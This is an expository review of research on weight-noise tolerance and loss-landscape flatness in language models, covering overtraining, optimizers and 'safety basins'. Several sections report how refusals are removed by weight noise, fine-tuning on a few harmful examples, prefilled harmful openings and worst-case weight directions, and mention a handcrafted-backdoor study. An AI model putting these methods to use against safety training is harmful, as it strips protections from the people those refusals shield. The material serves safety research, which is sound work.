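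Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether worst-case adaptive sharpness predicts performance on new data. Their measure, a rank correlation, is 1 if the sharper of two models always has the higher test error, −1 if it always has the lower, and near 0 if there is no pattern. Among 56 image classifiers with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task, it never exceeded 0.04, even on a harder test where their errors ranged from about 45% to 95%. Average-case sharpness, which is closer to the weight noise test, did not consistently predict test error either.

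Sharpness did better in one controlled setting. Among 200 image classifiers of an older design, it correlated strongly with test error within groups that used the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), but not across groups. It also varied with the learning rate (the size of the training steps), whether or not a higher rate helped the model. So a difference in noise tolerance is easier to interpret when two models share a training recipe, as in the comparison of narrow and general misalignment.

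da Silva and colleagues corrected for the symmetries of attention and found stronger correlations, but with inconsistent signs. For 72 image classifiers, the correlation between sharpness and the gap between test and training error went from −0.41 with adaptive sharpness to about −0.7 with their measure, so the sharper models generalized better. For 35 copies of BERT it went from 0.06 to between 0.28 and 0.38, so there the flatter ones did. They do not yet know why the sign changes, and without knowing the sign in advance, nobody can use the measure to predict which model is better.

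Perhaps no measure of this kind could predict generalization in every setting. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance to rescaling as necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved that flatness implies generalization for some two-layer networks, but found that for others some of the flattest solutions fail on new data. On the synthetic tasks in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat models generalized perfectly.

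A construction in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) bears most directly on whether noise can distinguish a general rule from memorization. Two networks receive a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and must output the product of the first two. One memorizes, with a separate neuron for each training example. The other has learned the rule and, in its simplest form, needs only four neurons, one for each combination of the first two numbers. In both networks, exactly one neuron responds to each training input, with the same total sensitivity to its weights. Their traces are therefore identical, so small absolute noise does the same average damage to both.

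Multiplicative noise would separate the memorizing network from the simplest generalizing one. With ten input numbers, the sum Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ is 92 for the memorizing network and 4 for the generalizing one. Each memorizing neuron adds up ten inputs and subtracts a constant nine times as large as one of them, so small percentage errors in these numbers can cause a larger percentage error in the result. In this case, whether the test can detect the difference between the networks depends on the type of noise.

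Harwani also trained small transformers on modular addition, a standard task for studying grokking. Penalizing sharpness during training led to flatter minima, but the models still only memorized the training data. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, led them to generalize.

### Random noise and worst-case change

The trace adds up curvature over all directions, so it can hide one very steep direction among many flat ones. For example, a model with 1,000 weights might have two behaviors, both at a minimum of their loss. Behavior A has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in the other 999, while behavior B has 0.5 in every direction.

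With σ = 0.01, the noise has a typical length of σ√1,000, or about 0.32. A worst-case step has the same length but points in the steepest direction. A step of length s along a direction of curvature c raises the loss by ½cs², and here s² is 0.1.

| | Behavior A | Behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 100 | 500 |
| Average rise from random noise | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Rise from a worst-case step of the same length | 5 | 0.025 |

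A looks five times as robust as B under random noise, but its loss rises 200 times as much as B's under the worst-case step. On average, random noise spreads its squared length evenly across all directions, so only a thousandth of it falls along A's steep direction. In general, the worst-case rise is N·λ/tr(H) times the average random rise, where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. This ratio is 1,000 for A and 1 for B. A real loss might level off before rising by 5, but A would still be more vulnerable to the worst-case step.

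Fine-tuning usually falls somewhere between these extremes. If it moves the weights by the same distance in a direction whose cosine with A's steep direction is c, it degrades A by 5c² and B by 0.025. (The cosine is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a perpendicular one, and the figure for B is the same in every direction.) A degrades more than B once c exceeds about 0.07. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03, so a slight tendency toward A's steep direction is enough to reverse the ranking. Such a tendency is likely if the new training data conflict with behavior A, because a small step in that direction changes A the most.

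A behavior that tolerates random noise may thus still be vulnerable to directed change, and a noise test alone cannot establish that it is entrenched. But if random noise damages a behavior, some directed change of the same length damages it at least as much, because the worst case is at least as bad as the average. Ordinary fine-tuning might not find that change, though.

In trained networks, the loss tends to curve steeply in a few weight directions and hardly at all in most others. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier measurements of this pattern in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. Chen and colleagues also found steep worst-case directions in every language model they examined.

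The variation in damage between seeds gives some indication of how concentrated the curvature is. For A, the damage depends entirely on how far the noise moves the weights along one direction, so its standard deviation is 141% of its mean. For B, 1,000 equal contributions average out, and the figure is about 4.5%. The large variation in refusals that Badkur and Dak found might therefore mean that refusals depend on a few directions of high curvature. This is weak evidence, because they measured a refusal rate and not a loss, and a steep slope or small margins could also cause large variation.

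### When the Hessian is degenerate

A Hessian is degenerate if the curvature is zero in some directions, as it is in 999 directions for behavior A. The loss can still vary along a direction with zero curvature. If the loss along a weight is w⁴, its curvature at the minimum is zero, so the trace formula predicts no damage, but the average rise is 3σ⁴. Doubling σ then multiplies the damage by 16, instead of by 4 as it would for a quadratic loss.

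The local learning coefficient still works in such cases. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate minima. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most t above the minimum. As t shrinks toward zero, V(t) shrinks roughly in proportion to t^λ, where the exponent λ (here not a curvature) is the local learning coefficient. For a loss of w², halving t divides the range of acceptable weights by √2, so λ is ½. For w⁴ it is ¼. If all N directions are curved, λ is N/2.

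The coefficient λ is a modern counterpart of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description length. Halving the allowed rise in loss adds about λ bits to the number needed to specify the weights. The coefficient avoids the rescaling objection because rescaling multiplies the volume by a constant and doesn't change the exponent. For large models, researchers estimate it by moving the weights randomly near their trained values, with a bias toward low loss, and measuring the average rise in loss.

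The coefficient is ½ for behavior A and 500 for B. Both the coefficient and random noise make A look simpler and more robust. The coefficient would still be ½ if A's one steep direction had a curvature of 10,000 instead of 100, so it doesn't show how much damage a worst-case step could do.

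## Why longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to noise

In several experiments, language models trained on more text withstood less noise. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more training produced deeper learning and deeper learning produced more noise tolerance.

The main evidence comes from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, in which Springer, Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. For a model with 30 million weights, 128 billion tokens is more than 4,000 per weight. A well-known rule for using computing power efficiently is to use about 20 tokens per weight, but developers often go far beyond that to get a better small model. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run in the study, so all the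 models finished at the same point in their schedules.

Springer and colleagues added Gaussian noise, scaled to the spread of the weights at initialization, to each finished model and measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) on the web text. At any fixed noise level, perplexity rose more in models pretrained on more tokens, which they call progressive sensitivity. Loss must also have risen more in these models, so the pattern is not an artifact of the perplexity scale. A given rise in loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor and so adds fewer points to a model that starts lower, yet the longer-trained models started lower and gained more points.

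### When sensitivity outweighs improvement

Longer pretraining improves the clean model but increases the damage from noise, so the noised model can get better or worse. Suppose that successive doublings of the training data lower the clean perplexity from 40 to 32, 28 and 26, while noise adds 2, 4, 7 and 11 points. The noised models then have perplexities of 42, 36, 35 and 37. Springer and colleagues found this U shape, and with more noise the turning point came after fewer training tokens. They call the decline in performance past that point catastrophic overtraining.

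Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. With a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning the 30-million-weight models on mathematics, code or question answering raised perplexity on web text more after longer pretraining. In practice, developers choose the learning rate that works best for the new task, and a smaller rate can limit the damage. Even with the best rate for each model, perplexity on web text eventually got worse with longer pretraining for four of the six fine-tuning datasets. Performance on the fine-tuning task also got worse for two of the six. In these models, longer pretraining therefore left general text prediction less entrenched and less tolerant of noise.

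The effect also appeared in a larger public model, OLMo-1B. After the same instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. But the public checkpoints came from different points in a single run, so they also differed in learning rate. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The trend may not hold for other kinds of network either. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining made small vision models more stable to perturbations during fine-tuning, but could make language models less stable.

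### An explanation from linear networks

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a network that multiplies its input by two d × d weight matrices in turn. It is trained to match a fixed matrix made up of d separate features, each with a strength s. It learns the features roughly one at a time, strongest first.

Learning a feature lowers the loss by s². It also requires larger weights, and the weights in each matrix amplify the noise in the other, so the average damage from noise rises by 2dσ²s. In total, the loss of the noised network changes by

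(2dσ² − s)s.

With d = 100 and σ = 0.1, the term 2dσ² equals 2. A feature of strength 5 lowers the noised loss by 15. A feature of strength 1 raises the noised loss by 1, because it lowers the clean loss by 1 but adds 2 in noise damage. As training continues, the network learns features too weak to make up for the noise damage they add.

In this calculation, the older features become only slightly more fragile. If we compute the damage separately for each output, half of the added damage falls on the new feature's own output and the other half spreads evenly over all d outputs. With d = 100, each older feature receives 0.5% of the added damage. A model can therefore become more sensitive to noise overall because of what it learned last, while its older abilities tolerate noise about as well as before.

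Noise also destroys a larger share of a weak feature than of a strong one. This network learns weak features last because they are weak, so the features it learned most recently are the most fragile. Being learned late does not itself make them fragile. It is unclear whether the same is true of language models, because perplexity averages over everything a model has learned and so cannot show which abilities became more fragile.

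### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, relate noise tolerance to the model's logits. For each prediction, they subtract every wrong token's logit from the correct token's logit. The mean of these differences is h. Their standard deviation is κ, which is also the spread of the wrong logits. The margin-to-spread ratio is

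ρ = h/κ.

Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 10 and two wrong answers have logits of 2 and 6. The differences are 8 and 4, so h = 6, κ = 2 and ρ = 3. If the wrong logits were 3 and 5, h would still be 6, but κ would be 1 and ρ would be 6. Doubling all the logits doubles both h and κ, so a model cannot raise ρ just by becoming more confident.

Now add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every logit. For a wrong answer chosen at random, the difference still has mean h, but its variance grows from κ² to κ² + 2σ², because both logits are noisy. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity can fall to zero or below, given its mean and variance. It guarantees that the expected share of wrong answers that stay below the right one is at least

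ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²).

If σ = κ, the denominator is ρ² + 3, so the guaranteed share is 9/12 (75%) for ρ = 3 and 36/39 (about 92%) for ρ = 6.

These figures measure the noise relative to the spread, which favors the prediction with the smaller spread. In the example above, σ = κ means σ is 2 for the first set of logits and 1 for the second. If σ is 2 for both, the guaranteed shares are 75% and 80%.

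The bound is also too weak to guarantee a correct answer. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a share of 92% would allow about 7,700 wrong tokens to overtake the right one, and one is enough to change the answer. Actual shares are usually higher than the guaranteed minimum. If the differences followed a bell curve, the shares for σ = κ would be about 96% for ρ = 3 and 99.97% for ρ = 6.

Noise in the weights reaches the logits only indirectly, so Li and colleagues checked whether ρ also predicts tolerance to weight noise. They measured both in 72 pretrained checkpoints with 30 to 600 million weights, using the median ρ over tokens that the model predicted correctly. They defined noise tolerance as the size of the noise, as a fraction of the size of each weight matrix, at which the loss rose by 0.05. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.83, and it was the same for a rise of 0.1. The checkpoints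 differed in size and training data, so some of the correlation may come from those differences rather than from ρ itself.

Interference between stored facts may be another reason why a model that has learned more can be easier to disrupt. Li and colleagues analyzed a simple memory that stores N facts in one d × d matrix. After one step of gradient descent, the ratio ρ is about d/√N when N is much larger than d, so storing four times as many facts roughly halves it. The ratio falls because each stored fact adds a random amount to the wrong logits of the others, which widens the spread of those logits. This fits Springer and colleagues' explanation, in which the damage also grows with the amount learned.

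### How the optimizer changes the result

Li and colleagues pretrained their models with two optimizers, using from 5 to 2,560 tokens per weight. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, scales each weight's step based on the size of that weight's recent gradients (the slopes of the loss). Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each weight matrix as a whole, making the update about equally large in all of its main directions. On some measures, which optimizer did better changed as the number of tokens grew.

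| Measure | Better at small budgets | Better at large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without noise | Muon | Muon |
| Rise in loss from weight noise | AdamW | AdamW |
| Loss after weight noise | Muon | AdamW |
| Margin-to-spread ratio ρ | Muon | AdamW |
| Balance of learning and forgetting in fine-tuning | Muon | AdamW |

The pattern in loss after weight noise had a few exceptions. For instance, with the strongest noise in the comparison, AdamW was already ahead at the smallest budget for the largest models.

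In the language models, AdamW tolerated more noise than Muon at all 36 combinations of model size and budget. It typically took 1.4 times as much noise to raise the AdamW model's loss by the same amount. Muon had the lower loss after noise at small budgets only because it started with a lower loss. As the budget grew, that initial advantage shrank and AdamW's advantage under noise increased. But in the simple memory, the order of tolerance did reverse, with Muon withstanding more noise than gradient descent when there were few facts per dimension and less when there were many.

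The ratio ρ ranks models well when they were trained with the same optimizer (correlations of 0.87 to 0.93), but it can give the wrong order for two models trained with different optimizers. At small budgets, for example, the Muon models had the higher ρ but tolerated less noise.

The reversal in fine-tuning came earlier for larger models. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per weight for models with 30 million weights, and at 10 tokens per weight for models with 600 million. A developer who chose between the two optimizers on pretraining loss alone would always pick Muon, and above those budgets would get a model that forgets more for the same amount learned.

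### Learning rate decay

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate contributes to growing sensitivity, along with the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which allows the weights to settle in sharper regions of the loss landscape.

The reason is easiest to see in ordinary gradient descent. In a valley with curvature c, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is 100 and η is 0.03, the factor is −2, so each step overshoots and lands twice as far away on the other side. If η is 0.015, the factor is −0.5, so each step halves the distance and the weights settle. In general, the weights can settle only where the curvature is below about 2/η, so halving the learning rate doubles that limit. Language models are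 trained with more complicated optimizers, and nobody has proved that the same rule holds for them.

Rofin and colleagues measured noise sensitivity at successive checkpoints of five language models. They added noise with σ = 0.00001 and recorded how much the models' predicted probabilities changed. Noise this small measures local curvature and is a poor guide to how much noise would make a behavior collapse. For two of the models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, the developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sensitivity stayed flat during the constant phase, even as the models processed more tokens, and rose sharply once the learning rate fell. SmolLM3-3B checkpoints from after that fall also forgot much more during later fine-tuning.

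They then tried to reproduce the jump. Starting from a late checkpoint of SmolLM3-3B, they trained one copy for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate and another with the rate lowered to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sensitivity was similar in both copies and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect the run was too short or a change of training data interfered, and do not claim to have shown that learning rate decay causes sharpness.

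Learning rate decay also cannot fully explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, because the learning rate fell to zero in all of them. It could still contribute, because each schedule stretched over the whole run and models with larger training budgets therefore spent more steps at low learning rates.

### Pretraining for flatter solutions

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the schedule more directly in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens each and varied only how long the learning rate took to fall. A shorter decay made the models less sensitive to Gaussian noise and reduced forgetting. Lowering the rate over the last 5% of training gave the best results after fine-tuning, even though lowering it over the last 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss. A higher peak learning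 rate had a similar effect to a shorter decay.

They also tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that steers training toward flatter solutions. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Models trained with SAM degraded less under Gaussian noise than models trained with AdamW, and the difference was largest for models trained on the most tokens.

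The SAM models also withstood fine-tuning better. When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned the 60-million-weight models on code until both reached the same loss on it, the pretraining loss rose by 0.5 in the AdamW model and by 0.1 in the SAM model. The rise was also smaller with SAM when they compared models that started with equal pretraining loss, so the benefit probably doesn't come only from SAM training more slowly, which would also make a model less sensitive.

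The models that were more robust to random noise were thus also more robust to fine-tuning, although fine-tuning moves the weights in a specific direction. Watts and colleagues measured the curvature in that direction and found that it increased with the number of pretraining tokens. It increased more slowly with SAM, so SAM had also flattened the loss in the fine-tuning direction. These results concern loss on general text, so they are weaker evidence about a single behavior such as refusal, which can tolerate noise without being entrenched.

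The method also worked on a larger model. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the usual recipe. The SAM version started with a slightly lower average benchmark score (42.9 compared with 43.2). It then lost 31% less performance after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less after they rounded its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

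A sensitive checkpoint does not always forget more, because forgetting also depends on how fine-tuning begins. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) replaces the usual abrupt switch from pretraining data to instruction data with a smoother transition. Performance fell with longer pretraining under the abrupt switch, as Springer and colleagues had found, but held steady or improved under the smoother transition, where the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the best result on one instruction dataset. Noise tolerance is therefore an imperfect guide to how deeply a model has learned something, even a general ability.

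### Comparing checkpoints and models

The optimizer, the learning rate schedule, the amount of data and the model's size can all change noise tolerance without changing how deeply a model learned a behavior. Size matters because loss basins tend to be wider in larger models. Suppose a behavior fails at σ = 0.004 in one checkpoint and at σ = 0.002 in a later one. The behavior may have become shallower, or a drop in the learning rate between checkpoints may have made the whole model more sensitive to noise.

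When training continues after a small change to the weights, the effect can depend on when the change was made. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applied a change of size 10⁻⁵ to the weights at one checkpoint, then trained the changed and unchanged copies for another 200 steps. The two copies had similar validation losses, but they disagreed on the most likely next token 35.7% of the time and on 16.2% of benchmark answers. This sensitivity was concentrated in particular periods of pretraining. Unlike this experiment, the weight noise test involves no further training, but the result shows that models with similar losses can behave very differently.

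A researcher comparing two checkpoints can measure several unrelated behaviors in both. If grammar, arithmetic and factual recall all lost half of their noise tolerance along with the behavior of interest, the cause is probably a change in the whole model. If only that behavior lost tolerance, it becomes more plausible that the model learned it differently. Comparing two behaviors within a single checkpoint controls better for changes in the whole model, because both behaviors share the same optimizer, schedule and data budget, but differences in margin and layer remain.

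## Abilities from pretraining compared with behaviors added by fine-tuning

If the most recently learned behaviors failed first under noise, a chat model's refusals, which usually come from fine-tuning, would fail before the general knowledge it gained in pretraining. It is harder to say when a model learned mathematics and coding, because pretraining text contains a good deal of both and developers often train on them again later. Comparing refusals with general knowledge is therefore the fairest test of whether newer behaviors fail first.

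### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around a chat model's weights in which it keeps refusing harmful requests. They tested Vicuna-7B-v1.5, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and two LLaMA chat models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and LLaMA3-8B-instruct, all of them openly available. For each model they drew a random Gaussian direction d and rescaled it so that its part in each layer i was as long as that layer's own list of weights θᵢ:

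d̂ᵢ = ‖θᵢ‖ dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖.

They then tested models with weights θ + αd̂, for α between −0.5 and 0.5. At α = 0.1, every layer has changed by 10% of its size, so α works much like the σ of noise scaled to each tensor. Each altered model answered 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A program counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

In all four models, the attack success rate stayed about the same near the original weights. Farther out, it rose almost like a step function until the models stopped refusing entirely. The flat region, or basin, was wider in LLaMA2-13B-chat than in the 7B version.

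A program that looks for refusal phrases also counts gibberish as a successful attack, so the collapse could partly reflect a general breakdown. But LLaMA2-7B-chat stayed fluent until α went beyond about 0.4 in either direction. At α = −0.25, it correctly calculated that a startup spending $8,000 one year and half as much the next had spent $12,000, but it also began writing a tutorial on spreading viruses. At α = 0.25, in the opposite direction along the same line, it still refused to help with viruses but replied that the startup question was unclear. These are single answers, but they illustrate how whether refusal or arithmetic fails first can depend on the draw of the noise.

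Peng and colleagues also tested LLaMA2-7B-chat on three subjects from MMLU. Its scores changed gradually, so they concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring, because Peng and colleagues measured knowledge by likelihood and refusals by generated answers. When Chen and colleagues scored both by generated answers, they found basins for both. Badkur and Dak's experiment also showed that the two scoring methods can give very different results.

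To summarize a safety basin in one number, Peng and colleagues proposed the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(α)],

where ASR(α) is the attack success rate in percent. The average covers values of α spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, leaving out any at which every attack succeeds. Three random directions were enough for a stable result. LLaMA3-8B-instruct scored 90.4, LLaMA2-7B-chat 85.3 and Mistral 82.0. For Vicuna, Peng and colleagues give 73.3 in one place and 77.4 in another. All four models had attack success rates of 2.5% or less before any change to the weights, so VISAGE separated models that an ordinary safety test would rate as similar.

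VISAGE measures the depth of a basin more than its width. Suppose model A refuses all requests up to α = 0.1, model B refuses 80% of requests up to α = 0.3, and neither refuses any beyond its limit. A scores 100 and B scores 80, although B's refusals withstand three times as much noise. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

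The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. An earlier Mistral model, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, scored 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one. Part of that drop may come from the unaltered model refusing less often without the prompt. But the model's weights and training history were the same in both tests, so a low score alone does not mean that a model learned refusal late in training or from only a brief period of it.

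### Whether later behaviors fail first

Chen and colleagues compared general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench) in chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. Their noise was absolute, so their α corresponds to σ.

The safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral. The coding basin was narrower than the general-knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen. If behaviors learned later had narrower basins, the safety basin would be narrower in all three models, not only in Mistral.

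Qwen's results show that the edge of a basin can be gradual. Its coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.86 at α = 0.002, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Its safety score remained perfect up to α = 0.001, while its mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change up to 0.0015. Judged by the first drop in score, refusals began to fail at slightly lower noise than general knowledge, even though the two basins were about equally wide overall.

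The tasks also differ in how much of an answer has to be right. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, and a refusal is usually recognizable from its first few words, but one wrong token can break a whole program. This could explain the narrow coding basin even if it makes no difference when the model learned to code. The explanation is incomplete, though, because GSM8K answers are also long and Qwen's mathematics score held up well. Chen and colleagues found that easier tasks tend to have wider basins. For example, MMLU was more robust than GPQA, a harder set of science questions.

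Chen and colleagues also tested three vision-language models. Reading text in images had the widest basin in all three, while safety and more complex reasoning about images had narrower ones. They suggest that later training stages add the more fragile abilities. That would fit a recency effect, but reading text is also the easiest of these tasks.

Basin width can keep changing long after a model has acquired an ability. Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights and found that its basin widened throughout training. Springer and colleagues had found that language models become more sensitive to noise with longer pretraining, but they compared separate, finished runs rather than checkpoints of one run. Basin width also depends on model size. Among Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion weights had no clear basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice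 as wide as the 7-billion model's.

Because a researcher can test only some of the possible noise directions, Chen and colleagues used a statistical bound to state, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01. If only 90% of directions were safe, 44 directions drawn at random would all be safe less than 1% of the time, so 44 safe draws in a row make a figure of 90% or lower implausible. The noise scale of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with their other results, since the same model's coding score was already zero at 0.006. Even if the bound is correct, some directions could still be very harmful.

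Other evidence suggests that refusals can be more fragile than reasoning. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani et al., 2025) found that adding Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models made them give harmful answers more often, while their step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. This result does not measure tolerance to weight noise, but it shows that which behavior fails first may depend on where the noise is added.

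*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) reports that a person can write a behavior into an image classifier's weights so that simple changes to the weights do not remove it. Such a behavior could be the last one added to a network and still be among the most noise-tolerant.

These results do not support a general rule linking how recently a behavior was learned to how well it tolerates noise. Refusals sometimes fail before general knowledge and sometimes last about as long, and differences in task difficulty, answer length and prompts could explain much of the variation. A better test would be to teach a model similar behaviors at different points in training, with the same amount of data for each, and then compare their noise tolerance.

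### Random noise compared with fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues hoped that VISAGE would predict how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. They tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA2 and Vicuna on small sets of harmful examples, with five passes through the data.

| Harmful examples | LLaMA2 attack success rate | Vicuna attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
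| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

LLaMA2 had the higher VISAGE score and was slightly safer at every stage. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and both lost most of their refusals after fine-tuning on only ten examples. Mixing 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones largely prevented the loss, so the content of the new data mattered more here than the difference in VISAGE scores.

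Chen and colleagues compared random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions more directly. To find a worst-case direction, they optimized a weight change of fixed length to raise the loss as much as possible. Every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they plotted in that direction. The same abilities had survived random changes of equal length, as expected if the loss is steep in only a few directions.

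Each fine-tuning direction was the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's weights before and after fine-tuning, scaled to the same length as the noise. Moving the weights toward Qwen's official long-context version was about as harmless as moving them in a random direction. The basin was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. In ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Moving the weights in that direction made safety collapse rapidly, but general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

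They found a similar split with code that contained hidden security flaws. Moving Qwen's weights in the direction favored by training on this code reduced safety sooner than moving them in the direction favored by secure code. General knowledge was about equally robust in both directions. The width of a behavior's basin can therefore depend on the kind of new training.

Chen and colleagues proved that basin width limits the damage from any fine-tuning, even in the worst direction. Let p be the average score of noised copies of the original model, and d the total distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Noised copies of the fine-tuned model then have an average score of at least

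Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a distance of 0.003 guarantees a score of 0.61. That is a very short distance, however. In one of their runs, fine-tuning on AdvBench moved Qwen's weights by 0.071, for which the guaranteed score is practically zero. Noise with σ = 0.003 has a total length of about 251 in the same model, some 3,500 times that distance. The guarantee is valid but too weak to establish that refusals will survive ordinary fine-tuning.

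They also suggested that, in practice, benign fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise, because fine-tuning is meant to improve a model. Their experiments with small GPT-2 models do not support this when noise and fine-tuning move the weights the same distance. They pretrained the models with different methods, then either added noise to the weights or fine-tuned them on C4, a collection of web text. One pretraining method, GO, added fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at each training step. Another, continuous dropout, added noise to the activations. The table gives the loss on the original pretraining text.

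| Pretraining method | Unchanged | Noise, σ = 0.025 | Fine-tuning, typical change of 0.0001 per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 4.62 | 4.90 |
| Light continuous dropout | 3.06 | 3.45 | 6.73 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.26 | 3.37 |

Fine-tuning did more damage than noise in all three models, although it moved the weights only 1/250 as far. The GO model withstood both kinds of change best, which agrees with the results from sharpness-aware pretraining. However, the dropout model tolerated more noise than the AdamW model but lost far more in fine-tuning. So even for general text prediction, ranking two models by noise tolerance can give the wrong order of entrenchment.

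Safety training gives another direction in which to move the weights. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version and called the result the alignment direction. Llama-2-7B stayed safe when its weights were moved far in this direction, but quickly became unsafe when they were moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They call this pattern a "narrow safety basin".

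The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.0006, so they were almost perpendicular. If harmful fine-tuning had simply reversed the original safety training, the cosine would have been close to −1. Almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions, so the random directions in which Peng and colleagues found wide basins must also have been nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction. Being perpendicular therefore cannot be what makes a change dangerous, although Yang and colleagues treat changes perpendicular to the alignment direction as the main danger.

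One defense penalizes weight changes outside the alignment direction during fine-tuning. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, a tenth of them harmful, it reduced the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without lowering accuracy on the intended task. Because the penalty applies to nearly every possible change, some of the benefit may come from changing the weights less overall.

### Safety training that changes only the first few tokens

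Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training is shallow in a sense unrelated to noise, because it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared aligned Llama and Gemma models with their pretrained versions as the models processed harmful answers. The predicted probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less later.

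A few opening words can make a model look safe. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests on a safety benchmark. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Continuing a refusal is a common pattern in ordinary text, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by teaching the model how to begin one.

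Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

They then fine-tuned the same chat model on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers was 1.5% beforehand, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. If they used an Adam-type optimizer, as is usual, the learning rate of 0.00002 means that probably no weight moved much more than 0.00012 in six steps. Noise with σ = 0.001 moves a typical weight several times as far, and Qwen's refusals withstood that noise without any loss. The two models differ, but the comparison suggests that directed training can change a behavior with smaller weight changes than random noise would need.

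The fine-tuning changed the predictions for the first few tokens most. To test whether these changes caused the harmful answers, Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with a training objective that strongly limited changes to the predictions for the first five tokens. Only 4.6% of answers were then harmful, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that refusals in these models are easy to remove in large part because they depend on the opening tokens.

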